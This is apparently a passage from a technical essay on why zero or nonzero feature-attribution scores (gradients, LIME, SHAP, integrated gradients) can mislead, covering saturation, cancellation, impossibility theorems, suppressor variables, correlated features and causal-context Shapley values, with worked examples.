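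### How a used feature scores zero at one input

**Saturation** happens when the output has nearly reached a limit. Take a classifier with one feature a, which returns the probability

f(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

At a = 0, the probability and the gradient are both 0.5. At a = 5, the probability is 0.99995 and the gradient is about 0.00009. Input times gradient, with a baseline of zero, is about 0.00045. Both scores are close to zero because the classifier is confident. Yet its confidence comes entirely from a, and changing a to −5 would reverse the prediction.

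Integrated gradients avoid the problem in this case. The line from the baseline at 0 to the input at 5 passes through the steep part of the curve, and the attribution is 0.99995 − 0.5, or almost exactly 0.5.

Raskutti and colleagues found the same pattern in a small study of MNIST. They used a pretrained image classifier to compute attributions for every pixel in ten pictures of the digit 0. They chose the five that the network rated most likely to be a 0 and the five it rated least likely. On the confident, correct predictions, both the gradients and input times gradient were nearly zero across the whole picture. Integrated gradients, computed in ten steps from the baseline, still gave large values. Where the gradient had not vanished, multiplying it by the input made the pattern clearer by suppressing pixels close to the baseline.

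Ten pictures judged by eye cannot show how common the problem is, particularly when the researchers chose the most extreme predictions. But the cause is the shape of the final conversion to a probability, which many classifiers share. An analyst who applies the zero-interval rule to such a classifier could therefore discard features that the model relies on for its most confident predictions. Taking the gradient before the conversion removes this kind of saturation. In the example above, that means taking the gradient of 2a, which is 2 at every input.

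The gradient is also zero at turning points. Both x² and cos(x) are flat at x = 0, but moving x by 0.5 in either direction changes x² by 0.25. A continuous feature rarely falls exactly on a turning point, but a significance test also fails to detect a nonzero gradient in a band around it. At x = 0.04, the gradient of x² is 0.08. If the posterior for that gradient is centred on the right value with a standard deviation of 0.08, its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.24 and contains zero.

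A feature can have a zero gradient because it interacts with another feature whose value is zero. In the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂. At any input with x₂ = 0, this gradient is zero, and changing x₁ alone has no effect, however large the change. But x₁ is still locally relevant there, because every neighbourhood of the input contains points where x₂ is not zero, and at those points changing x₁ changes the output.

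The baseline alone can make an input-times-gradient score zero. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel scores zero even if turning it white would change the prediction. The gradient and LIME do not have this weakness, because neither multiplies by the distance from a baseline.

### Cancellation over many inputs

Scores that are far from zero at individual inputs can still average to zero or fall on both sides of it. The two coins from the first section, where the target is 1 exactly when the coins differ, are an extreme case. With heads written as 1 and tails as 0, the formula f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab gives the right answer for every pair of coins. Its gradient with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is 1 when b is tails and −1 when b is heads. The gradient averages zero and ranges from −1 to 1 over the inputs, so the zero-interval rule discards a. The same calculation discards b, even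 though flipping either coin always changes the output from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Liu and colleagues tested nFBST on an eight-feature function that shows how often this can happen. Its inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and its formula is known, so no estimation is needed. The table gives the central 95% range of each score over the inputs, with a baseline of zero.

| Feature | Term in the function | Gradient | Input times gradient |
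|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | x₀² | −1.90 to 1.90 | 0.001 to 1.90 |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁x₂ | −0.95 to 0.95 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| x₃ | cos(x₃) | −0.81 to 0.81 | −0.81 to −0.001 |
| x₄ and x₅ | exp(x₄x₅) | −1.47 to 1.47 | −0.35 to 1.41 |
| x₆ | 0.1x₆ | always 0.1 | −0.095 to 0.095 |
| x₇ | none | always 0 | always 0 |

The rule keeps only x₆ when applied to the gradients, though x₆ has the smallest effect of the seven features that matter. It keeps only x₀ and x₃ when applied to input times gradient. Both versions discard x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅, which also matter, along with the useless x₇.

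Gradient and input times gradient disagree because multiplying by the input changes the signs of the scores. Multiplying the gradient of x₀² by x₀ gives 2x₀², which is never negative, so positive and negative scores no longer cancel. For 0.1x₆, multiplying turns a constant gradient of 0.1 into 0.1x₆, which is negative for half of the inputs. For the product x₁x₂, both scores can be positive or negative. Input times gradient also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of −1, the score for x₆ becomes 0.1(x₆ + 1), which is positive at almost every input, so the rule keeps the feature.

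Raskutti and colleagues describe cancellation as a recurring problem for methods that average. Integrated gradients average signed slopes along a path, so these slopes can cancel at a single input. For x² with the baseline at −1 and the input at 1, the slopes on the way down and up are equal and opposite, so the attribution is zero. Integrated gradients avoid some failures of the plain gradient, but a zero score from this method does not show that the output is independent of the feature either.

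### When LIME misses a feature

LIME fits a line over a neighbourhood, so its coefficient is already a kind of average before it is pooled over inputs. Suppose the perturbed inputs cover −1 to 1 evenly, all have equal weight, and are not binned. The best straight line through x₀² is then flat, because the function rises by the same amount on both sides of zero. The perturbed inputs and weights are the same whichever input LIME is explaining, so the slope is zero at every input.

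For x₀² on its own, more queries only narrow the interval around zero, the fixed value around which the coefficients concentrate. About 95% of runs with 5,000 perturbed inputs give a slope between −0.018 and 0.018. With 500,000, the range narrows to about ±0.0018. An analyst who reads this narrowing as growing certainty that the feature is uninformative is becoming more confident in a wrong conclusion.

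LIME's default quartile bins change the result again. The bins run from −1 to −0.5, −0.5 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The average of x₀² is 0.5 higher in an outer bin than in an inner one. The earlier formula for linear models also works for sums of one-feature functions if these averages replace the feature's means. It gives a coefficient of +1/3 in either outer bin and −1/3 in either inner bin, at any kernel width. At a single input, repeated runs give an interval well away from zero. Over many inputs, half of the coefficients are near 1/3 and half near −1/3, so the percentile range contains zero. Moving x₀ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the sign, though the gradient hardly changes.

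Binning helps much less with interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg also derived the coefficient for a product of one-feature functions. With eight features and the default kernel width, their formula gives about 0.02 for x₁ at the input x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, where the gradient is 0.9. The coefficient is small because LIME draws the features independently over the whole range, so x₂ is negative almost as often as it is positive and the effect of x₁ nearly cancels. With 5,000 perturbed inputs, most runs of LIME on the full eight-feature function would give a coefficient within about 0.04 of 0.02, so an interval over runs would contain zero.

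LIME can give a zero score to a feature the model uses, even when the model is linear. *Explaining the Explainer* analysed a simplified LIME that draws perturbed inputs from a single normal distribution, uses bins, and weights each point by its actual distance from the input. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with ten input features, a kernel width of 1 gave average coefficients of about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero and that of x₁ was not, although the two features have effects of the same size.

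This happens when the weighting shifts the average of the sampled values to the exact middle of the input's bin. The feature then has the same weighted average inside the bin as outside it, so being in the bin makes no difference to a linear model's output. If the sampling distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bin containing the input value ξ has midpoint m, the critical width ν satisfies

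ν² = σ²(ξ − m) / (m − μ)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. For standard normal samples and ξ = 0.5, the quartile bin runs from 0 to about 0.67, its midpoint is about 0.34, and the critical width is about 0.69. Nothing about these values would alert a user.

Garreau and von Luxburg later analyzed the default version and found that the kernel width cannot give a zero coefficient to a feature that a linear model uses, because the coefficient does not depend on the width. The number of bins still can, as in the earlier example with five bins. For a nonlinear model trained on wine data, they found that changing the width could reverse the sign of a coefficient. If the coefficient changes smoothly with the width, it must be zero at some width in between, so the feature appears unused at that width.

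### What the impossibility theorems cover

Switching to integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem but can make the zero-interval rule less reliable, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat reading the attributions as a hypothesis test, in which the user sees only the attributions at one input and has to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near that input. For example, the user might have to decide whether the output stays constant or rises when feature j moves by up to δ.

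Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the prediction at the input minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear, in their definition, if each feature's score depends only on its own function when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

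For every such method, and any way of turning the score into a decision,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest chance, over all models that fit the first description, that the user correctly accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest chance, over all models that fit the second description, that the user correctly rejects the first. If the user detects an effect with at least 90% probability in every model that has one, then in some models without the effect the user also reports it at least 90% of the time. A user who ignored the score and guessed at random could do as well.

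Two one-feature models show why a zero score does not mean the model ignores the feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The model f returns 0 everywhere. The model g falls from 0 to −0.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises with slope 1 and returns to 0 when the feature reaches 1. Both models return 0 at the baseline and at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 0 − 0 = 0 in both. But near the input, f is flat and g is rising. The general proof works the same way, by bending the model outside the region of interest until the attribution reaches any chosen value. This requires a baseline with some weight outside that region and a class of models that can represent such bends, as neural networks of moderate size can.

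The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at the input more than a quarter of the time.

They also cite a 2021 study of which patients cancer trials exclude, in which a team led by Ruishan Liu took Shapley values (the scores that SHAP computes) close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival risk. The theorem shows that the scores could not establish this without further assumptions about the model, though the conclusion may still be correct.

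The theorem does not cover the gradient or LIME, because neither is complete. It also does not cover input times gradient, which is complete for linear models but not in general. In the example, the gradient at the input is 0 for f and 1 for g, and input times gradient has the same values, so both scores differ between the models. For g, integrated gradients give 0 and input times gradient gives 1, so the remainder in the earlier result of Taimeskhanov and Garreau is −1. The remainder can be this large because g has a sharp corner.

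Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can reliably separate models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not, as long as the change in the feature is small enough. How small depends on the model. For example, the gradient of x² is zero at x = 0, which is a good guide to a change of 0.05, since the output moves by only 0.0025, but a bad guide to a change of 1, which moves the output by 1. They prove no corresponding result for LIME.

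Their experiments compared the methods on moderate changes to the features. For each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 test inputs. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how much the output varied. They counted a feature as mattering at an input if this variation exceeded the 80th percentile of the variations they measured on other inputs. They checked whether features with large absolute attributions were the ones that mattered.

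SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is weak evidence against LIME in general, because each explanation was fitted with 100 perturbed inputs, while even the smallest images have 784 pixels. Too few samples can't explain the result for gradients, which were computed exactly. However, a network's response to a 10% change in a pixel can differ considerably from what its slope at one point would suggest.

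### What many inputs and squared scores can repair

Defenders of the significance test can accept these failures but reply that most of them involve a single input or an average of signed scores. Someone who examines many inputs will find ones that are far from a turning point, where the feature differs from its baseline and the feature it interacts with is not zero. Squaring the scores before averaging, as Horel and Giesecke do, then prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling.

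On the eight-feature function, this works perfectly. The average squared gradient is 1.33 for x₀, 0.33 for x₁ and x₂, 0.27 for x₃, 0.49 for x₄ and x₅, 0.01 for x₆, and 0 for x₇. Only the useless feature scores zero. The coins also pass, because the squared gradient is 1 for every pair. (These values come from a known function. Estimated ones need a correction for bias like the one Jeremiah Liu uses.)

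nFBST avoids cancellation by testing each input separately, so a slope of 1.5 at one input and −1.5 at another count as two effects. But its final step, taking the median over the inputs, can miss a feature that matters at fewer than half of them. Take max(0, x − 0.5) with x uniform between −1 and 1. Its gradient is zero for 75% of the inputs and 1 for the rest. Even with a perfect estimate of the function, the median would favour no effect, while the average squared gradient would be 0.25. A lower quantile would also catch the feature, at the price of more false alarms.

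Squaring the scores and averaging them over many inputs does not fix other failures, because they occur at every input examined. If the classifier is confident about every case in the dataset, all the gradients of its probabilities are small. A decision tree has zero gradients almost everywhere. The equal-weight LIME fit to x₀² has a slope of zero at every input. The analyst has to change the score instead, for example by using the output before it is converted to a probability, by comparing the tree's predictions a fixed step apart, or by giving LIME a narrower kernel and sampling close to the input.

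Bilodeau and colleagues recommend checking more directly, by changing the feature many times and looking at the output. Suppose the output changes by at least ε somewhere within the allowed range, and never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. The output must then differ from its starting value over a stretch at least ε/L long, and with enough random queries, some will land in that stretch. Unlike a zero gradient, a long series of unchanged outputs is therefore evidence about the whole range, but only if L is known.

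The number of queries the check needs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels of an X-ray, and the user wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With L = 1, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time without ever reporting a false one. The method is therefore practical for a small watermark but not for an entire image.

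## The case that the scores describe the model and not the data

Querying a model over the whole range of a feature can show whether the model's output depends on that feature, but not whether the feature carries information about the target, because the calculation doesn't use the target. Gradients, input times gradient and LIME don't use it either. They rely on the model's slopes or outputs, which the target affects only through training.

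In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that people still read such scores as facts about the data. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on tissue linked to cancer, and a geneticist wants to find genes associated with a disease. Both need to know how the features relate to the target, which they can't learn from a description of the model alone.

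Reading the scores as evidence about relationships in the data is common, at least in business research. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used LIME or SHAP and found that 42.5% did this. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals and more than half among the rest. Most of this evidence concerns SHAP, which 94% of the papers used, while 13% used LIME.

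Haufe and colleagues formalize the readers' expectation as a requirement called the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a significantly nonzero score always implies that the feature is marginally informative, meaning statistically dependent on the target. None of the three scores meets this requirement, because of suppressors.

### A feature that only cancels noise

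Suppose the target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One instrument measures z plus a disturbance d, which is independent of z, and another instrument measures only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Guessing z from x₂ alone is no better than tossing a coin. If d has a standard normal distribution, the best guess from x₁ alone is right 84% of the time. With both features the answer is always right, because

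x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

The best model is therefore f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is a suppressor. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −1 at every input, and LIME without bins also gives x₂ a score of −1. Input times gradient, with a baseline of zero, gives −x₂, which is nonzero whenever there is a disturbance to remove.

More data will not correct this. A linear regression recovers the coefficient of −1 exactly from a few samples. If the instruments add their own noise, the interval narrows around a negative value as the sample grows. So the zero-interval rule keeps x₂, and an analyst who concludes that x₂ alone predicts z is wrong.

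Haufe and colleagues use an example of this kind to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the disturbance changes in the real world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. The gradient for x₂ instead describes what happens when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed. In the data, that can happen only if z also changes by enough to keep x₁ fixed.

### The noisy version and its weights

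Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more realistic case. The target is again z = ±1, but both features contain noise:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normal, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The feature x₂ is still independent of z. The best classifier predicts 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with the weights

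w₁ = α

w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂

where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²) scales the weights to a total length of 1. The weight on x₂ is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated or x₁ has no noise. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has the slightly larger one. It earns its place, since adding it raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

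Wilming and colleagues note that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Part of that imbalance comes from the units. If both features are rescaled to have the same spread, the suppressor's weight in this example is always smaller than the informative feature's, but it still isn't zero.

The result is immediate for the gradient, because the gradients of a linear model are its weights. For LIME, Wilming and colleagues rely on Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the gradients of a linear model. They do not analyse input times gradient by name, but the standard version of SHAP gives x₂ a score of w₂x₂ here, which equals input times gradient with a baseline of zero.

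Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the predictions become, also gives the suppressor a nonzero score. This affects a common test of attribution methods, which removes the features a method ranks highly and checks whether the model's performance drops. Removing a suppressor lowers performance, so a method that ranks one highly passes the test.

Some methods do give x₂ a score of zero. The simplest, called Pattern, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For x₂ this is

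w₁ · c·s₁s₂ + w₂ · s₂² = α·c·s₁s₂ − α·c·s₁s₂ = 0

The direct contribution of x₂ cancels the contribution of the noise it shares with x₁. Computing this covariance requires knowing how the features vary together in the data, which neither a gradient nor LIME takes into account.

Refining the three scores cannot supply that missing information. The model x₁ − x₂ could also be applied to a second dataset, in which x₁ and x₂ are independent and the target is their difference. In that dataset, x₂ does predict the target on its own. The model is unchanged, so its gradient and input-times-gradient scores at any given input are unchanged too. LIME draws each feature separately, so its coefficients also match if each feature has the same distribution in both datasets. x₂ then has the same scores in both datasets, although it is marginally informative only in the second.

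Suppressors of this kind are plausible in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts an age-dependent baseline. If high blood pressure indicates the disease, age then gets a negative weight. A doctor who sees that weight might conclude that older patients are less likely to have the disease, or distrust a model that is working correctly.

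But perfect independence is rare in real data, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. If age has even a slight association with the disease, a large score for age no longer violates the statistical association property, although nearly all of the weight may still come from removing the baseline. The property only tests whether an association exists, not whether the size of a score is appropriate.

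### Image tests with suppressors and watermarks

An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), measured how much suppressors matter when there are many features. It used synthetic images of 8 by 8 pixels. Patches of pixels in the upper left and lower left corners carried information about the class, and correlated noise affected every pixel. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, covered the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class, to help remove the pattern from the upper left one.

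The study trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. It then measured how often a randomly chosen informative pixel received a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. LIME's median stayed near 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate. Pattern and several related methods came close to 1.

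Binning does not explain LIME's low score, because these runs used no bins. Suppressors may not fully explain it either. For a linear classifier, LIME should roughly agree with the gradients, yet plain gradients ranked just behind the two best methods on single images.

A more recent experiment suggests that something other than suppression can dominate in photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another, it appeared on half of the images in each class, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained with the informative watermark learned to use it. Their AUROC for telling the animals apart was 0.92 on similar images, but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated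 the class.

If attributions tracked information, the watermarked area should have scored much higher for those networks than for the others. Instead, it scored high whenever the test image had a watermark, even for networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's relative score, while the watermark's relationship to the class explained at most 3%.

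Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients and four other methods, but not LIME or plain gradients. The scores also fell substantially when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. Some of the effect may come from multiplying by the distance from a baseline, which integrated gradients and input times gradient both do.

### Redundant features and wide intervals

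With a suppressor, the interval excludes zero although the feature predicts nothing on its own. Redundant features cause the opposite problem, and an ordinary linear regression is enough to show it. Let

y = x₁ + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1. A second feature, x₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of ρ = 0.99 with x₁. Both features have a variance of 1, and the analyst fits a model with both of them to 100 samples. The standard error of each coefficient is approximately

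1 / √(n(1 − ρ²)) = 1 / √(100 × 0.0199) ≈ 0.71

Without the correlation it would be 0.1.

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, correlation 0 | Standard error, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of x₁ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Sum of the coefficients | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The 95% interval for x₁ contains zero whenever the estimate is below about 1.39. The estimates scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so this happens in about 70% of samples. In about two thirds of samples, the intervals for x₁ and x₂ both contain zero, and the rule discards both features. Yet x₁ alone explains half of the variance of y, and x₂ alone explains 49%.

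The last row of the table gives the sum of the two coefficients, which has a standard error of only 0.10, so its interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. An analyst can therefore be confident that the pair matters without being able to tell which feature is responsible. Estimating the coefficient of x₁ as precisely as in the uncorrelated case would take about 5,000 samples, and no sample size would be enough if the features were exact duplicates.

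A defender of the rule can fairly say that the wide interval is correct. It reflects what x₁ adds once x₂ is known, which is very little. Dropping x₁ and keeping x₂ would raise the variance of the prediction error from 1 to only about 1.02. The mistake is to treat the two results as independent and drop both features at once. If an analyst removed one feature and refitted the model, the interval for the other would shrink and move away from zero.

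More flexible models have the same difficulty, because several of them can fit the data equally well while relying on different features. Wang and colleagues trained models on 81 simulated datasets and compared the ten best for each, which were all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset, SHAP ranked one feature first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Across the datasets, both LIME and SHAP matched the true relationships well on average but badly in some cases, mainly because the features were correlated.

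### Does LIME follow the model or the planted truth?

When features are redundant, a score can be faithful to the model and still miss the features that a designer made informative. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, tested this on a synthetic classification task with three informative features and seven redundant ones. Each redundant feature was a mixture of the informative features and random noise. The share of noise, λ, ran from 0, where the redundant features were exact combinations of the informative ones, to 1, where they were pure noise.

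They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs. From each run they took the three features with the largest scores. They then asked how strongly the runs supported each of two hypotheses: that the important features were the three planted ones, and that they were the three the forest relied on most.

The weight of evidence for a hypothesis is the logarithm of the factor by which the runs change its odds. Conti and colleagues gave any set of three features a prior probability of 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7, and used the share of runs that return exactly that set as the new probability. If 25 of the 50 runs return it, the odds become 1 to 1, and the weight of evidence is log 7. The weight is infinite if all the runs return the set and minus infinity if none do.

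At low noise, LIME scores matched the forest much more closely than they matched the planted features. The forest was using redundant features, and the scores reflected this. From λ = 0.70 upwards, the two weights of evidence converged because the redundant features had become too noisy to be useful, so the forest had to use the planted ones.

For λ between 0.50 and 0.70, LIME agreed better with the planted truth than with the model it was supposed to explain. At λ = 0.65, narrowing LIME's kernel brought the two levels of agreement closer together. Conti and colleagues suggest that the forest's output curves sharply near the inputs and that the default kernel is too wide to capture this. If so, LIME's scores were partly right about the data because the kernel missed how the model behaves near the inputs.

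Two aspects of the design affect how much the low-noise result counts against LIME. A random choice of three features out of ten would match the planted set with probability 1/120, far below the prior of 1/8, so LIME can have a negative weight of evidence without doing worse than chance. Also, at λ = 0, almost any three of the ten features determine the planted three exactly. The redundant features then carry the same information about the target, so calling them unimportant reflects how the designers built the data, since nothing in the data distinguishes the planted three.

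### When the question is about the model

Someone auditing a particular model can reply that the scores should describe the model. If a bank's model changes its decision when one entry on a form changes, the applicant and the regulator want to know, whether or not that entry is informative in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which kind of explanation is better depends on the application.

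Chen and colleagues compared two versions of SHAP. The interventional version changes features without regard to the correlations between them. For a linear model, it equals input times gradient, with each input measured from its average in the data. The observational version measures how the expected output changes as each feature's value becomes known, so correlated features share the credit, which can include features that the model does not use. In a model of mortality that did not use body mass index, the observational version still gave body mass index a substantial score because it correlates with features that the model did use.

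The audit case used a logistic regression trained on real loan data to predict default. Both versions were used to rank each applicant's features, and the top features in each ranking were then set to their average values, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more. This is good evidence for input times gradient as a guide to changing a linear model's output, though that is exactly what the test measures.

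For the scientific case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. The observational version found more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking. They also tried an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. This improved the interventional ranking because it made the choice between near-duplicates less arbitrary.

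Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different questions answered, but they doubt that even an auditor can learn enough from the model alone. Suppose a hiring model puts a nonzero weight on sex. It might be exploiting an association between sex and job performance, or it might be subtracting a difference between the sexes from another measurement so that its output does not depend on sex. The gradient is nonzero in both cases, but an auditor would judge them very differently.

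Advice to applicants has a related limit, because changing a suppressor can change the model's output without affecting the actual outcome. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

### Suppressors and interactions are informative together

Another reply is that a suppressor is informative when combined with other features. In the example with two instruments, x₂ alone carries no information about z, but adding it to x₁ raises accuracy from 84% to 100%. This conditional sense of "informative" is the one that matters to an analyst deciding which features to drop. The significance test described earlier has the same aim. By that standard, the interval around −1 correctly marks x₂ as informative.

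Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that suppressors depend on the target once the other features are known, but they object that such features "can be of little interest in practice" and need a different interpretation from features with a direct relationship to the target. A researcher looking for a biological marker of a disease would not want the disturbance d on the list, but an engineer building a diagnostic device would want to measure it.

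The strongest argument against a purely marginal standard is that testing features one at a time rejects every feature that matters only in combination, along with every suppressor. In the earlier example of two coins, whose rule is known as XOR, neither coin is informative on its own, so a method with the statistical association property must give both a score of zero.

### Adding causal context

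In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) concede this point and try to keep interactions while excluding suppressors. (Their example of an interaction, the product of two binary variables, doesn't quite work because each variable predicts the product on its own, but XOR does.) They argue that data alone cannot, in general, distinguish interactions from suppressors, and that an analyst also needs to know what causes what.

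Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. Breakfast has no effect on whether a patient has diabetes, so C and Y are independent. But both raise glucose, and a large breakfast makes diabetes a less necessary explanation for a high reading. With the distributions that Martin and Haufe chose, a reading of 125 implies a probability of diabetes of about 81% if C is 30, but only about 3% if C is 60.

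The best model therefore has a negative slope in C. On the log-odds scale, where the model is linear, the gradients are 0.4 for glucose and −0.16 for breakfast. A reader might wrongly infer that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values give the same impression. They average how much the prediction of Y changes when C is learned alone and when it is learned after the glucose reading. Learning C alone changes nothing, so the negative score comes entirely from the case where the reading is already known.

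Martin and Haufe change how the other features enter the calculation. Instead of observing their values, they imagine setting them from outside. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context of a set of other features S becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means that someone fixes the features in S by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. They average these differences over all possible sets S, with the same weights as ordinary Shapley values, and call the result the cc-Shapley value, for causal context.

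If someone forces a patient's glucose to 125, the reading no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes. Knowing about breakfast (C) then doesn't help predict diabetes (Y), so C gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its score, including the extra accuracy that comes from correcting for breakfast. The method therefore credits the feature that carries the signal with the benefit of removing noise. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always gets zero if the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, implies that the feature is independent of the target.

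This result does not apply to the coins, because each coin is independent of the target only by a coincidence of the XOR rule, and the graph has an arrow from each coin to the target. Each coin's cc-Shapley value is 0.25 when the coins differ and −0.25 when they match. The method therefore gives both coins nonzero values, but an analyst who applied the zero-interval rule to those values across inputs would still discard both.

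Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on a simulated diabetes dataset in which a high body mass index raised the risk. Ordinary Shapley values gave body mass index a negative relevance, and cc-Shapley values corrected the sign. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley values stayed closer than ordinary ones to each protein's individual relationship with the target, but the true importances were unknown, so the values could not be checked against them.

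To compute cc-Shapley values, the analyst must already know the causal graph, and the graph must include every common cause of the variables. This requirement is hard to meet in the exploratory studies where people most often use attributions. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, each one has 524,288 possible contexts, and each context requires fitting two models. cc-Shapley values also describe the process that produced the data, so they do not explain any particular trained model. A bank that wants to know why its own software rejected an applicant would still need a score that describes the software.

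## What the width of an interval measures

Two analysts can get very different intervals for the same feature's score without either making a mistake. Suppose one reruns LIME 100 times on a single model and gets scores between 0.28 and 0.32. The other trains 20 models on the same data and gets scores between −0.4 and 0.9. Under the zero-interval rule, the first analyst keeps the feature and the second discards it. The intervals differ because each includes only the variation its analyst sampled, and the first analyst held the model fixed.

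The significance test is valid only if the interval's width measures uncertainty about how the feature and the outcome are related in the world. Most intervals around attributions measure something more limited, and what would shrink them depends on their source.

| What the analyst varies | What stays fixed | Effect of more computation | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's perturbed inputs | The model and the way of perturbing | More queries shrink the interval towards zero width | None, because the interval concerns one existing model |
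| The training seed | The dataset and the network's design | More seeds narrow the interval for the average score, but not the spread between networks | Can reduce the spread, but not if features are exact duplicates |
| The training data, by resampling | How the data were collected, and any bias in the training method | More resamples only measure the same spread more precisely | Usually narrows the interval |
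| Draws from an approximate posterior | The prior, the assumed form of the model and the type of approximation | More draws only trace the approximation more finely | Usually narrows the interval |

### LIME's perturbed inputs

An analyst can estimate LIME's run-to-run spread without rerunning it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced BayesLIME, which produces an interval for each coefficient from a single run. It assumes that the model's output at a perturbed input z is a weighted sum of the features plus an error:

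f(z) = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + ε, where ε ~ Normal(0, σ²/π(z))

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and π(z) is the proximity weight, so the formula allows larger errors further from the input being explained. The error ε is the gap between the model and the linear fit, not measurement noise, because the model always returns the same output for the same z. BayesLIME combines the recorded outputs with a weak prior to get a posterior for the coefficients. The posterior mean is LIME's ordinary coefficient, and draws from the posterior give the 95% credible interval.

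When each feature is either on or off, with equal probability, the variance of a coefficient is roughly

4s² / (π̄N)

where N is the number of perturbed inputs, π̄ is their average weight and s² is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Suppose s² is 0.01, the average weight is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.03. With 100 perturbed inputs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09 and contains zero. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.024 to 0.036. The rule changes its verdict although the model, the data and the coefficient are the same, because the analyst queried the model more often.

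Slack and colleagues use this formula to estimate how many queries a user needs for an interval of a chosen width. For pictures of the digit 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, depending on the picture. A fixed number of queries therefore gives some inputs much wider intervals than others.

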